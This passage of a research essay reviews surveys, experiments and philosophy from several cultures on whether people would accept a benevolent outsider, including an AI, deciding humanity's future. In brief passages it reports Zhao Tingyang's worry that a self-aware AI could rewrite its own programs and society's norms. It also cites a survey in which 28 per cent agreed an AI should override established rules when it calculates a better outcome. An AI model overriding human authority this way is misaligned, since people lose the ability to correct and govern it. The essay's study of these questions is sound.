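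The vote was also an act of self-government, because the people of Liechtenstein chose to let the prince overrule them and can reverse that choice. Since a constitutional reform in 2003, 1,500 citizens have been able to start a referendum on abolishing the monarchy, and the prince can't veto the result. Bhutan's constitution likewise allows parliament and the voters to remove a king. Both peoples may defer to their rulers, but they can also dismiss them, which nobody could do to the benevolent outsider.

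Daniel Bell has proposed a referendum on whether to be governed by unelected leaders. This would also be self-government if voters could hold another referendum later. If they couldn't, the first generation would be deciding for all later ones. Liechtenstein's 2012 referendum doesn't show whether people would accept giving the prince a veto that no future vote could remove, because nobody there proposed that.

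### Human rulers only

Every ruler in these surveys and votes was human and would have governed a single country. No one asked people whether humanity should make its own future, or whether they would mind if something else did, so the answers mostly show how people would divide power among themselves.

The ranking of countries could even reverse if the ruler were not human. Swedes who reject a strong leader may do so because they expect unchecked leaders to abuse their power, and some might accept a ruler that would never do so. Indians who want a strong leader may want one who shares their history or religion, and might refuse an outsider however well it governed. The voters who kept the prince's veto were loyal to a family that had reigned over their country for three centuries, and a newcomer could not earn that loyalty just by being wiser.

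To find out, pollsters would have to describe a human ruler and a non-human ruler who achieve the same results, then ask people about each one, both when voters could remove that ruler and when they couldn't.

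## Experiments on choice and control across cultures

Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond when someone else makes a decision for them. The decisions are usually small, such as the colour of a marker pen or whether to fine people who don't cooperate. Most of the studies compare East Asians with North Americans or Europeans.

### Two models of the self

Many of these experiments build on *Culture and the Self* (1991), in which the psychologists Markus and Kitayama proposed that Americans tend to have an independent model of the self. In this model, people are separate individuals who should discover and express what is distinctive about them. In many Asian cultures, they argued, people have an interdependent model and see themselves as connected to others, so they pay attention to what others need and try to fit in. Someone with an independent self should care a lot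 about making their own choices, whereas someone with an interdependent self might be just as content if a parent chose for them. Ge and colleagues have since used the two models to study how much control people want over AI.

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, extended the comparison to India with six studies of middle-class Indians and North Americans. The Indians made choices that matched their personal preferences less closely than the North Americans did, and cared less about expressing those preferences by choosing.

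Weisz, Rothbaum and Blackburn distinguished two ways of feeling in control in *Standing Out and Standing In* (1984). In primary control, people change the world to suit themselves, for example by influencing someone or getting rid of a symptom. In secondary control, they adjust to the world as it is and get as much satisfaction from it as they can. Weisz and colleagues thought Americans rely more on primary control and Japanese people more on secondary control. One form of secondary control is to identify with someone powerful and share in their success. People who identified with the benevolent outsider could feel in control of a future they had not chosen.

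It is often hard to tell which kind of control someone is using. In a reply to two Japanese psychologists, Weisz and colleagues accepted that the same act can involve both. An employee who goes along with her manager's plan may be adjusting to it, or earning the goodwill she needs to change it later. According to *Is Primacy of Primary Control Universal?*, people may also want primary control but hesitate to use it, especially if they worry about making mistakes. Sawaumi and Yamaguchi (2019), in *Control Orientations in the East and West*, reject the idea that Westerners try to change the world while Easterners change themselves. Yamaguchi had argued earlier that people who value harmony do change the world, but often through a go-between or as a group, to avoid confrontation.

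The broad contrast between East and West has not held up well. Matsumoto's *Culture and self* (1999) reviewed the studies that Markus and Kitayama had relied on and concluded that the evidence severely challenged their theory. Maricopa's textbook chapter *Beyond East and West Differences* describes a later project in which 71 researchers studied 55 cultural groups in 33 countries and rejected a simple division between independent and interdependent cultures. Other psychologists asked people in 27 countries how much control they wanted. The Japanese wanted the least, but individualist and collectivist countries did not generally differ, so Japan may be a poor guide to the rest of Asia.

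### When a mother chooses

Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, tested the two models on children aged seven to nine at two schools in San Francisco. About half of the 105 children were Anglo American, and the others were Asian Americans who spoke Chinese or Japanese at home. Each child saw six sets of anagrams on different subjects and six coloured markers. Some children picked a set and a marker. The experimenter picked for others, and the rest were told that their mothers had picked. The last two groups actually got the same subjects and colours that children in the first group had picked, so the materials did not differ. Afterwards the children had a few minutes of free time, and the researchers timed how long they kept working on the anagrams.

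The Anglo American children solved more than twice as many anagrams when they chose for themselves as when anyone else chose. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. In *The Art of Choosing* (2010), Iyengar writes that this group solved about 30 per cent more anagrams than Asian American children who chose for themselves, and twice as many as those for whom the experimenter chose. One girl asked the experimenter to tell her mother that she had done it just as her mother said.

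In a second study, older children played a computer maths game, and the choices were even less important, such as the name of a spaceship. This time the Asian American children did best when they heard that their classmates had chosen, and worst when the choice came from younger children at another school.

These results don't necessarily favour the benevolent outsider, even though some children did better when they weren't in charge. The outsider is more like the experimenter than a mother. The Asian American children did worst when the experimenter, a well-meaning adult, assigned their anagrams, although the anagrams were equally good. They apparently cared how close they felt to the person choosing. Humanity deciding its own future is more like the class choosing a spaceship than a child choosing alone, and the Asian American children responded best when their class chose.

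The experiment had fewer than 20 children in each group, all living in one American city. Bao and Lam (2008) ran similar studies with Chinese children and found a weaker pattern. Children who felt close to their mother or teacher were about equally motivated whether they or that adult made the choice. Children who did not feel close to the adult were more motivated when they chose for themselves.

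### Endorsing what one does

Bao and Lam drew on self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to this theory, everyone needs autonomy, which means endorsing what one does rather than doing it alone. Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010) explain that choice is only one of several things that support autonomy. A child who gladly works on anagrams her mother picked is therefore autonomous, while a child who picks her own because she is afraid of looking babyish is not.

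Valery Chirkov and colleagues tested the theory in 2003 with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They described various customs, some individualist and some collectivist, and asked people why they would follow them. The possible reasons ranged from pressure by others to guilt to a belief that the custom was important. In all four countries, people who followed customs for reasons they endorsed reported greater well-being, whatever kind of customs they were. People also found it easier to endorse customs that treat everyone as equals than customs that rank some people above others.

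A meta-analysis by Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, totaling nearly 13,000 people. The correlation between autonomy and well-being was a little under 0.5 and did not differ significantly between the two regions. Because people rated both on questionnaires, some of the correlation may arise only because cheerful people give higher ratings to everything. But that would not explain why the correlation is about as strong in East Asia as in the United States.

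This is good evidence against the claim that only Westerners need autonomy, but autonomy in this sense doesn't require a say in government. A subject who wholeheartedly agrees with an emperor's decrees has it, and so would people who wholeheartedly agreed with the outsider's plans. Self-determination theory therefore gives people a reason to object only if they feel forced into the future the outsider chooses. Chirkov and colleagues' finding about ranked customs suggests that many would feel forced, though the study looked at everyday behaviour rather than government.

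### Seeing groups as agents

For humanity to decide its own future, people have to act as a group, and East Asians may find this easier to imagine than Americans do. In 1999 Tanya Menon and colleagues compared how American and Japanese newspapers covered traders whose unauthorised deals had cost their firms enormous sums, such as Nick Leeson, who brought down Barings Bank in 1995. American journalists wrote more about the trader, while Japanese journalists wrote more about the organisation. When the researchers then asked people in the United States and Hong Kong to explain the behaviour of someone who fitted badly into a team, those in Hong Kong were more likely to attribute it to the team.

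In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar used such findings to argue that people from interdependent cultures are "more collectively agentic", meaning that they see action as coming from the group as well as from individuals. If they are right, people with an interdependent model of the self have a reason to object when an outsider acts in their group's place. That model could therefore make them care more about collective self-determination, even though it makes them care less about choosing for themselves.

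But a journalist can blame a bank for its losses without thinking that the bank should run its own affairs. The groups in these studies were firms, teams and school classes, and none of the researchers asked whether people think of humanity as a group that acts.

### Voting for a rule or having it imposed

Economists have studied small groups that vote on their own rules. In *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), 276 students at Brown University in the United States played a prisoner's dilemma for money. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, that player got 60 and the other got 10. Each player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. After ten rounds, the students voted in groups of four on whether to fine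 anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the 60 points to 48. Under the fine, cooperating was the better choice only for a player who was almost certain that the other would cooperate too.

A computer then randomly followed or ignored each group's vote. If it ignored the vote, it randomly imposed the fine or left it out. This let Dal Bó and colleagues account for the possibility that people who vote for a fine are more cooperative to begin with. They compared students who had voted the same way and played under the same rule, but differed in whether their group had chosen it. In this comparison, the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points when the group had voted for it and by 36 when the computer had imposed it.

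In a 2006 experiment in Switzerland, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found a large benefit from voting. *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values* (Vollan, Landmann and colleagues, 2013) adapted their game for 150 students in Beijing and 149 factory workers in Hubei province. Each player in a group of three had 10 points. Each point contributed to a common pool gave all three members half a point, so the group gained but the contributor lost. A law fined players 2 points if they contributed fewer than 10, a fine too small to make a selfish person contribute. Everyone played one round without the law, one with the law that the researchers imposed, and one in which the group voted on it.

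| Cooperation with the rule in force | Group voted for the rule | Rule imposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Americans who had voted for the fine** (share who cooperated) | 82% | 58% |
| **Americans who had voted against it** (share who cooperated) | 41% | 42% |
| **Swiss players** (share of points paid in) | 64% | 38% |
| **Chinese players** (share of points paid in) | 59% | 60% |

The American figures are for the first round after the vote. Because the games differed, only comparisons within each row are safe, though the Swiss and Chinese rows can be compared with some caution. Chinese players responded to a law they had voted for about as well as Swiss players did. Unlike the Swiss players, they responded just as well to a law that someone else had imposed.

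In the 2017 version of their study, Vollan and colleagues emphasise that Chinese participants cooperated most in the "stylized authoritarian environment". Overall, players contributed 60 per cent of their points under the imposed law, 50 per cent in the voting round and 47 per cent without a law. But 63 per cent of groups in the voting round rejected the law, and players in those groups contributed almost a full point less than they did when there was no law and no vote. When the law was in force, players contributed almost the same amount whether or not their group had voted for it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that voting on a law can reduce cooperation if the group rejects it than that Chinese people work better under orders.

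Attitudes also varied within China. The players answered questions about obeying authority, and those who valued obedience more than average paid in more under the imposed law whether or not they had wanted it. Among those who valued it less than average, supporters of the law paid in 1.4 points more when their group had voted for it than when the researchers had imposed it. The American supporters of the fine had behaved similarly. Because the players decided anonymously and for money, they had less reason to hide their attitudes than people answering survey questions about Xi Jinping.

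The evidence from other countries is mixed too. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviews many cooperation experiments and concludes that voting often helps, but not always. People in Uganda cooperated more under monitors they had elected than under monitors chosen at random, but researchers in Liberia found no such benefit. *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019), a follow-up to the Brown experiment, tested voting on a task where each person's pay depended only on their own work. Participants added up numbers, and they got no more sums right when they had voted for the payment scheme than when the computer had chosen it. Voting may therefore help mainly when people need to rely on one another.

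Benjamin Olken's 2010 experiment in 49 Indonesian villages comes closer to the benevolent outsider case, because two ways of choosing development projects led to broadly similar projects. Some villages chose by direct vote and others at meetings of representatives. Villagers were much more satisfied with the projects where they had voted. They may have valued having a say, or the vote may have reassured them that local leaders had not steered the choice for their own benefit.

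Cooperation is only an indirect sign of what people value, since someone can obey an imposed rule and still want a say in it. Vollan and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the Beijing students whether they would give up part of their fee to vote, and 31 per cent were willing. But some of them may have been paying for the result they wanted rather than for the vote itself.

### What people will pay to decide

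*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to separate what people will pay for a decision right from what they expect to gain by using it. Participants can make a decision themselves or delegate it to someone else, and they must state the terms on which they would delegate it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna has a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 points if she makes the decision herself. Ben could decide instead, and he can improve her chances by working harder. Anna says she will let him decide only if he gives her at least a 65 per cent chance. At exactly 65 per cent, she doesn't mind which of them decides.

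This doesn't yet give the value of deciding in points, because the answer depends on how Anna feels about risk. Later, therefore, the researchers offer her the same two prospects as simple lotteries, in which neither she nor Ben decides anything. Bartling and colleagues call them the control lottery (here, the 50 per cent chance) and the delegation lottery (the 65 per cent chance). For each one, Anna names the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. The value she places on deciding for its own sake is then:

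intrinsic value = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery

If a participant values the delegation lottery at 58 points and the control lottery at 45 when neither comes with the right to decide, the intrinsic value of that right to her is 13 points. She treated the two lotteries as equal when the control lottery came with the right, so the right must have made up the difference.

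Most participants in the Zurich experiment placed a positive value on deciding. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery about a sixth more than the control lottery.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, refined the method and used it in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake. This is probably the strongest experimental evidence that the attitude is not just Western, particularly since Japan is where people said they wanted the least control. Ferreira and colleagues also tested three possible motives: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance (wanting to depend on oneself). Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country.

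That finding doesn't fit either of the main objections to the outsider very well. If people cared most about independence from others, they would have Pettit's reason for resisting a kind master. A self-reliant person wants to achieve the result themselves, and would object to another human deciding for them as much as to an alien doing so. So the finding doesn't support Williams's view that people prefer humans to be in charge out of loyalty to the species.

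Ferreira and several other economists later surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries for *Freedom counts* (2025). Participants compared sets of options that other people might have. An overwhelming majority gave freedom some value for its own sake, and the results were very similar in every country. Most of them also judged how free people were by how many options they had. By that measure, people could be very free even under the benevolent outsider.

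### From small tasks to humanity's future

A participant in these decision-right experiments controls the whole decision, whereas one person among eight billion would have almost no effect on humanity's direction. If people want to decide mainly because they are self-reliant, a tiny share in humanity's decisions might not satisfy them any better than the outsider's rule would. The wish to decide may also work differently in groups. When economists repeated Bartling's method with teams, those that reached decisions smoothly valued making them much less than individuals did, and often not at all, while teams that had trouble agreeing valued it very highly.

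Group size also affects the benefit of voting. Markussen and Tyran describe an experiment in which the benefit was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. One reason is that in a small group each vote reveals more about what the others will do. They point out that researchers know little about whether large electorates benefit at all.

Small tasks could also lead researchers to underestimate how much people care. A child who is happy for her mother to choose a marker may feel differently at twenty about whom she marries, and differently again about whether humanity keeps exploring space or having children. The Chinese workers who paid under an imposed law risked at most a few hours' wages.

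The participants in these experiments were also already under a kind of outside rule, because the researchers set the tasks, payoffs and fines. They had usually agreed to this and could go home afterwards. Anna might lose 13 points by letting Ben decide once, but she could reasonably ask for far more to let him decide everything from then on, with no way to take back control.

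## What philosophers and publics in different countries say about AI deciding for people

AI is the first non-human candidate for running people's affairs that pollsters routinely ask about. Attitudes to AI differ between countries, but most of the evidence concerns AI helpers, doctors and companions rather than rulers, so it doesn't directly test the common impression that people in China, or in East Asia generally, would mind less if machines took charge.

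### Chinese philosophers on intelligent machines

Bing Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* offers three explanations for why people in China have panicked less than people in the West about AI threatening humanity's existence. Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, and has discussed the subject with many Chinese philosophers.

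The first explanation is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above everything else. In the classical picture, humans stand between heaven and earth and flourish by following the laws of nature. Buddhists consider them one kind of sentient being among many. On this view, people have always lived alongside beings that surpass them in some way, and Daoist tradition is full of immortals, so an AI could be just another "super-being". Song also thinks Chinese culture is unusually comfortable with uncertainty. An unpredictable future seems normal because the *Book of Changes*, a classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, teaches that everything constantly changes. Finally, people in all three traditions are expected to examine and improve themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore think humans may be the real problem, because people who are not ethically responsible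 cannot build a moral machine.

None of these ideas implies that AI should decide for people. Xunzi did not think humans were supreme in the universe, but he thought they had their own role, which was government. People who are comfortable with change still have to decide which changes to accept, and following the advice to look inward gives them more work to do. Song even finds a possible reason to restrict AI in the first explanation. Because AI is not a natural development, respect for natural ways of life may require people to guide it and sometimes suppress it, as many philosophers in China have been advocating.

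Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers, like many Western commentators, are deeply concerned that people are losing their autonomy and free will, and that human life may lose its purpose. Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that look after elderly parents could weaken the family. The calm Song describes is mainly about machines destroying humanity, but the benevolent outsider would bring about something much closer to a loss of autonomy.

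Some of the calm had little to do with values. Many of the philosophers were not convinced that machines would ever become more intelligent than people, according to the overview of *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection of essays by nine of them that Song edited. That view was easier to hold in 2021 than it is now. Someone who doesn't expect superior machines to exist can be calm about them without accepting their rule. The overview adds that living with more capable beings "will not inevitably lead to a dystopia", but people could agree and still refuse to be governed by them.

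Zhao Tingyang also contributed to Song's collection, but he is very worried about AI. He is best known for reviving the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", as a model for a world political order. In 2022 he published a book on superintelligent AI, which Xuejian Zhou reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Zhao thinks the possibility that AI will become self-aware is more dangerous than what it can do today. A machine with free will could rewrite its programs and society's norms to suit its own needs, and humanity might not survive. He therefore wants superintelligent AI to be built with a self-destruct mechanism. He also argues that only a *tianxia* system, which would include everyone and have the authority to stop dangerous projects anywhere, could manage the risks of such technology.

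Zhao's argument from danger would not apply to a benevolent outsider. But a self-destruct mechanism would give humans a way to get rid of the machine, which they lack in that case. As Zhou describes the book, Zhao also fears that superintelligent AI would disrupt people's "subjectivity", roughly their standing as the ones who think and act for themselves. A benevolent AI could do that too. A *tianxia* system would at least keep the world under human control.

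Daniel Bell, who has defended rule by able leaders whom voters do not elect, takes a more practical approach to AI in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026). He starts from two ideals he finds in Chinese political culture: the Confucian ideal of humane and harmonious relationships, beginning with the family, and the communist ideal of people doing creative work while machines do the labour society needs. Self-driving cars serve both ideals, because passengers can talk to their families or paint. Bell welcomes robot carers if they give elderly people more time with their loved ones, but he suggests making the robots ugly so that nobody becomes attached to them. He accepts AI teachers only where no human teacher is available, because Confucian teachers earn their students' trust and set an example.

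Bell's two ideals could be extended to a machine that governs people, although none of these machines does. The Confucian objection to AI teachers would also apply to an AI ruler, if rulers are supposed to teach by example. The communist ideal could support the opposite conclusion. Friedrich Engels expected "the administration of things" to replace government over people, and a communist might regard administration as necessary labour to leave to machines. That conclusion would depend on whether deciding a civilisation's direction is necessary labour or creative work.

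### Control and connection

Philosophers' views may not be typical of the public, and Song notes that people in rapidly industrialising China often do put humans first. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earlier studies of ordinary people's attitudes, *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. They expected people who see themselves as more connected to their surroundings to care less about controlling AI. Each participant read about one of six imaginary future systems, such as an AI that manages a home, monitors endangered species or finds faults on an assembly line. Participants rated how important it was for people to control what the AI did and to feel a connection with it, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important), and chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

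| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance of control over AI (1–5)** | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| **Importance of connection with AI (1–5)** | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| **Preferred AI with autonomy to AI with little** | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| **Preferred AI that sets the terms of interaction to people setting them** | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese people and European Americans differed by 0.49 points on the importance of control and 1.20 points on connection. Both groups rated control well above the middle of the scale, so they differed only in how much they wanted it. Cultural group accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers about control, compared with 17 per cent for connection. The two ratings had only a weak negative correlation, so wanting a closer relationship with AI did not have to mean wanting less control.

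The last two rows of the table are harder to explain as a difference of degree. About half of the Chinese respondents preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms. But they were choosing between two short descriptions of a system for, say, a house or a factory, not an AI with power over a country. Someone who wants a household assistant to use its initiative may still expect to be able to switch it off.

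Ge and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They recruited the Chinese participants in Beijing, though the participants came from various regions. About 70 per cent of the Chinese sample were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans. The Chinese participants were also almost nine years younger on average and ranked higher on the income scale. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the checks for careless answers, against about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences in responses remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, age, income and familiarity with AI, but other differences between the samples could still matter. Three groups of this size also can't represent "East" and "West". African Americans, who are also Western, were closer to the Chinese than European Americans were on connection and autonomy.

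### Algorithms in parliament

A 2021 poll by IE University in Spain found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm, compared with 75 per cent of people in China. Support differed more within Europe than between Europe and China. About two-thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, while about the same proportion of British people opposed it. Journalists nonetheless took the results as a sign of how tired people were of politicians. The poll is now mainly of historical interest, because few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI. The algorithm would also have had to share power with the remaining human members.

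In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in Britain and Japan for *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025). They asked how far people would support AI helping members of parliament to make better decisions, and how far they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The scale ran from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). They analysed answers from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan.

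| Average support (1–5) | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **AI helping members of parliament** | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| **AI or robots making the decisions** | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents rejected AI decision-making outright. Japanese respondents were less opposed, and they distinguished less sharply between an AI that helps and an AI that decides. Survey researchers have often noticed that Japanese respondents tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, which could explain some of this difference. The Japanese average was still on the side of opposition, even though Japan's government promotes AI enthusiastically and its people have long been considered friendly to robots.

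Pickering and colleagues found little sign that people who prefer AI to politicians are simply fed up with politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI make politicians' decisions, and in Britain trust in government made no significant difference. University graduates in both countries were slightly less willing than others to let AI decide, although in Britain they were more willing to let it help. This could mean better-informed people see a stronger case for leaving decisions to humans, but the differences were small, and graduates may just have absorbed their country's official ideals more thoroughly.

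Respondents were not told to assume that the AI would decide well. Pickering and colleagues found that fear of AI lowered support in both countries and belief in its benefits raised it, so at least part of the opposition depends on what people expect AI to do.

### Doctors, companions and governments

Far more people will let AI do something for them personally. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 30,994 internet users in 35 countries gave in July and August 2023. Respondents said whether they agreed with four statements about using AI. The percentages below are averages across the 35 countries.

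| Role | Average willing | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A companion for day-to-day tasks** | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| **Talking through a minor mental health problem** | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| **Teaching one's child** | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| **Diagnosing oneself as a doctor would** | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Trust in online information was the best predictor of willingness, while loneliness hardly mattered, even for companions. Women were less willing than men in every role. Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for these and other personal characteristics and still found differences of up to nearly 30 percentage points between countries. They attribute these differences to national context, which could include culture but also practical conditions. A parent whose local school has one teacher for eighty children has a good reason to accept an AI teacher,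 whatever they think about human self-determination.

A patient who consults an AI doctor can ignore the diagnosis or find another doctor, so the patient isn't handing over power as the study's title suggests. If nearly half of people would let AI diagnose them and very few would let it govern them, their views are consistent.

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper from a Hungarian research institute, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) looked for political reasons why countries differ in their attitudes to AI. They used a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, and compared each country's average acceptance of AI with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less and considered it less trustworthy.

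Democracy alone accounted for nearly half of the variation in acceptance between countries. But more democratic countries also tend to have richer, older populations that report knowing less about AI. Once Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for such differences, the association shrank by about two-thirds. A country five points higher on the index then scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales of attitudes to AI. The association remained statistically significant for acceptance and trustworthiness, but not for willingness to rely on AI.

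Kiss and Rosa-García's most important test here was to add a measure of individualism. If people resist AI because Western culture teaches them to value independence, this should remove the association with democracy. But the association with acceptance and trustworthiness remained. It also remained when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. They suggest that people who live under opaque governments get used to unexplained decisions, and so accept them more easily from a machine.

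If so, wariness of AI has more to do with the institutions people live under than with being Western, much as Taiwanese people came to insist on elections after they had voted in them. But democracies might equally teach their citizens to be wary. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because 47 countries are too few to separate many possible causes and because Kiss and Rosa-García compared countries at one time instead of following them over time. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. Democracy also can't explain why Britain and Japan, both long-established democracies, differ so much over AI in parliament. And the survey measured general approval of AI, which someone could give while thinking of a translation app rather than AI that decides for people.

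### Even if AI decided more accurately

The best available evidence comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that regularly surveys people around the world about AI. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, 1,103 people from 69 countries answered questions about AI and democracy. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence.

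This removes the most obvious practical objection, that the AI would make mistakes, which Pickering and colleagues' question left open. Other objections remain. An accurate AI could serve the company that built it, and the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that in earlier rounds of the project, 55 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. "Accurate" is also an odd word for a good law. A criminal sentence can be accurate if it fits the crime, but there is no correct answer to how much to spend on schools or space travel. Some people may have said "never" because they did not think accuracy was what such decisions needed.

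The participants were not representative of the world's population. The project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had reliable internet access, two-thirds were under 35, and most lived in cities. The project says that the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll. With an average of 16 people per country, the sample is too small to show whether Chinese and Swedish participants answered differently. But in Britain and Japan, younger people were more willing than older ones to let AI decide, so a sample with more older people would probably have produced even more "never" answers.

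In the same post, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 36.6 per cent of people agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. This seems to conflict with the 65.8 per cent, but the two answers may have come from mostly different people, since the figures add up to only just over 100 per cent. In that case, a large minority would accept AI government and a majority would not.

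This is unlikely, because when the project asked in the same round how people would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf. If the same participants answered both questions, at least nine in ten of those who thought AI could outperform their representatives still preferred some other arrangement. They may have thought that politicians are easy to outperform, and that they could do better themselves with some help. Or they may have thought that being good at deciding doesn't give anyone the right to decide. Few people think parents should choose whom their grown-up children marry, for example, even though parents often know better.

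Only the second explanation would be evidence that people value self-determination for itself. To tell the two apart, the project would have to find people who think AI would decide better than they would, and ask them whether it should decide. An earlier question came fairly close. According to the project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, 28 per cent of participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. That minority is not negligible, and some of them might welcome the benevolent outsider.

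### A figure with three meanings

The same review states that 58 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, a more striking number for anyone arguing that the public is ready for AI government. The project's other pages contradict this. In *How the World Lives with AI*, 58 per cent is the share who trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and only 37 per cent agree that AI could decide better. Lena Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an account of the fourth round, instead reports that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so.

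The 58 per cent almost certainly measures some kind of trust. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that only 38 per cent of participants in the sixth round agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives, and *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports the same figure for three rounds combined. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* exaggerates this support when it says that "the global public consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, since most participants had not agreed with the statement.

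This kind of trust also doesn't imply that people want to hand over control. People say they trust their family doctor more than a chatbot, and they still expect the doctor to ask before operating. In the sixth round, about eight in ten people wanted AI to ask permission before acting in important matters such as money or medical care, even if this made it slower.

### Who is affected by the decision

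Participants in the ninth round could read and vote on one another's explanations. One of the most popular was that humans should make the decisions because "we humans are the ones affected" by them, whereas the AI is not affected at all. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group that the Collective Intelligence Project measured agreed with it. This reason differs from Williams's loyalty to the species and from the self-reliance that seemed to explain why people in France and Japan valued making their own decisions. It doesn't depend on how good the ruler is, so it would still apply to a perfectly benevolent AI.

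The argument would apply less well to a ruler with something at stake. Aliens who settled on Earth would have to live with its climate and its wars, and an AI might have interests of its own. By this reasoning, such rulers would be entitled to a share in the decisions, but not to make all of them. The argument could also count against human rulers, because a king in a palace may be little affected by the laws he makes for farmers.

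Participants did seem to apply it to humans. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to make community decisions for them, and 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to. The most popular choice, at 49.7 per cent, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves. People also preferred AI help to human help in several areas. For decisions about local taxes and resources, 47.8 per cent wanted help from AI and 28.0 per cent from a human. These people objected to someone else making the decision, and were not especially attached to having other humans involved in politics. Their view is closer to Pettit's objection to a master than to Williams's resistance to aliens. It also means that their answers don't show whether they would prefer a human emperor to a non-human one.

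They were more open to giving AI smaller roles. About 31 per cent would be comfortable having AI write their arguments, 27 per cent would let it present them, and nearly 10 per cent would send it to a meeting in their place. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules and give a quick answer than attend a longer meeting in person. Nearly half said one of the main barriers to having a say was that their view would not change anything, so they may have felt they would lose little by staying at home.

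The project warns that "democratic surrender" could become the default, which resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. For example, the residents of a town could all believe that AI should never make the rules, yet still let it draft their proposals, speak for them at meetings and apply the bylaws. Eventually, hardly anyone there might remember how to change a bylaw.

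## Whether wide agreement would show that the value survives reflection

If people in very different cultures all valued humanity's deciding its own future, many would take this as a sign that the value is more than a local habit. Their reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. People in many traditions value collective human self-determination for itself.
2. They came to value it largely independently of one another.
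3. The best explanation of their agreement is that people tend to keep this value when they have full information, think clearly and give rival views a fair hearing.
4. Therefore the value is probably stable on reflection.

The classical texts and the surveys only partly support the first premise. But the argument is still worth testing as if that premise were true, because people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to reflection.

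The third premise assumes that people in different traditions have already done some of the careful thinking, since thinking that nobody has done yet can't explain what people believe now. Confucians and Muslims, for example, have argued about rulers for centuries. If careful thought tends to lead people to a value, people in traditions with a long enough history of argument should tend to hold it.

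### When agreement counts as evidence

The best-known argument of this kind is about God. A character in Plato's *Laws* cites the fact that both Greeks and barbarians believe in the gods as proof that gods exist. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, examines a more modest version, in which widespread belief is one significant piece of evidence among others.

People often treat what others believe as evidence. Someone who thinks the recycling lorry comes tomorrow will change her mind if all her neighbours have put their bins out today, because they may know something she doesn't. Even when she has the same information as everyone else, their conclusions help her check her own reasoning. Mill thought that other people's opinions should only prompt a thinker to look for the reasons behind them, but Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes too. So a philosopher in Oslo who has read everything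 a Confucian in Taipei has read can still gain some confidence from learning that they agree.

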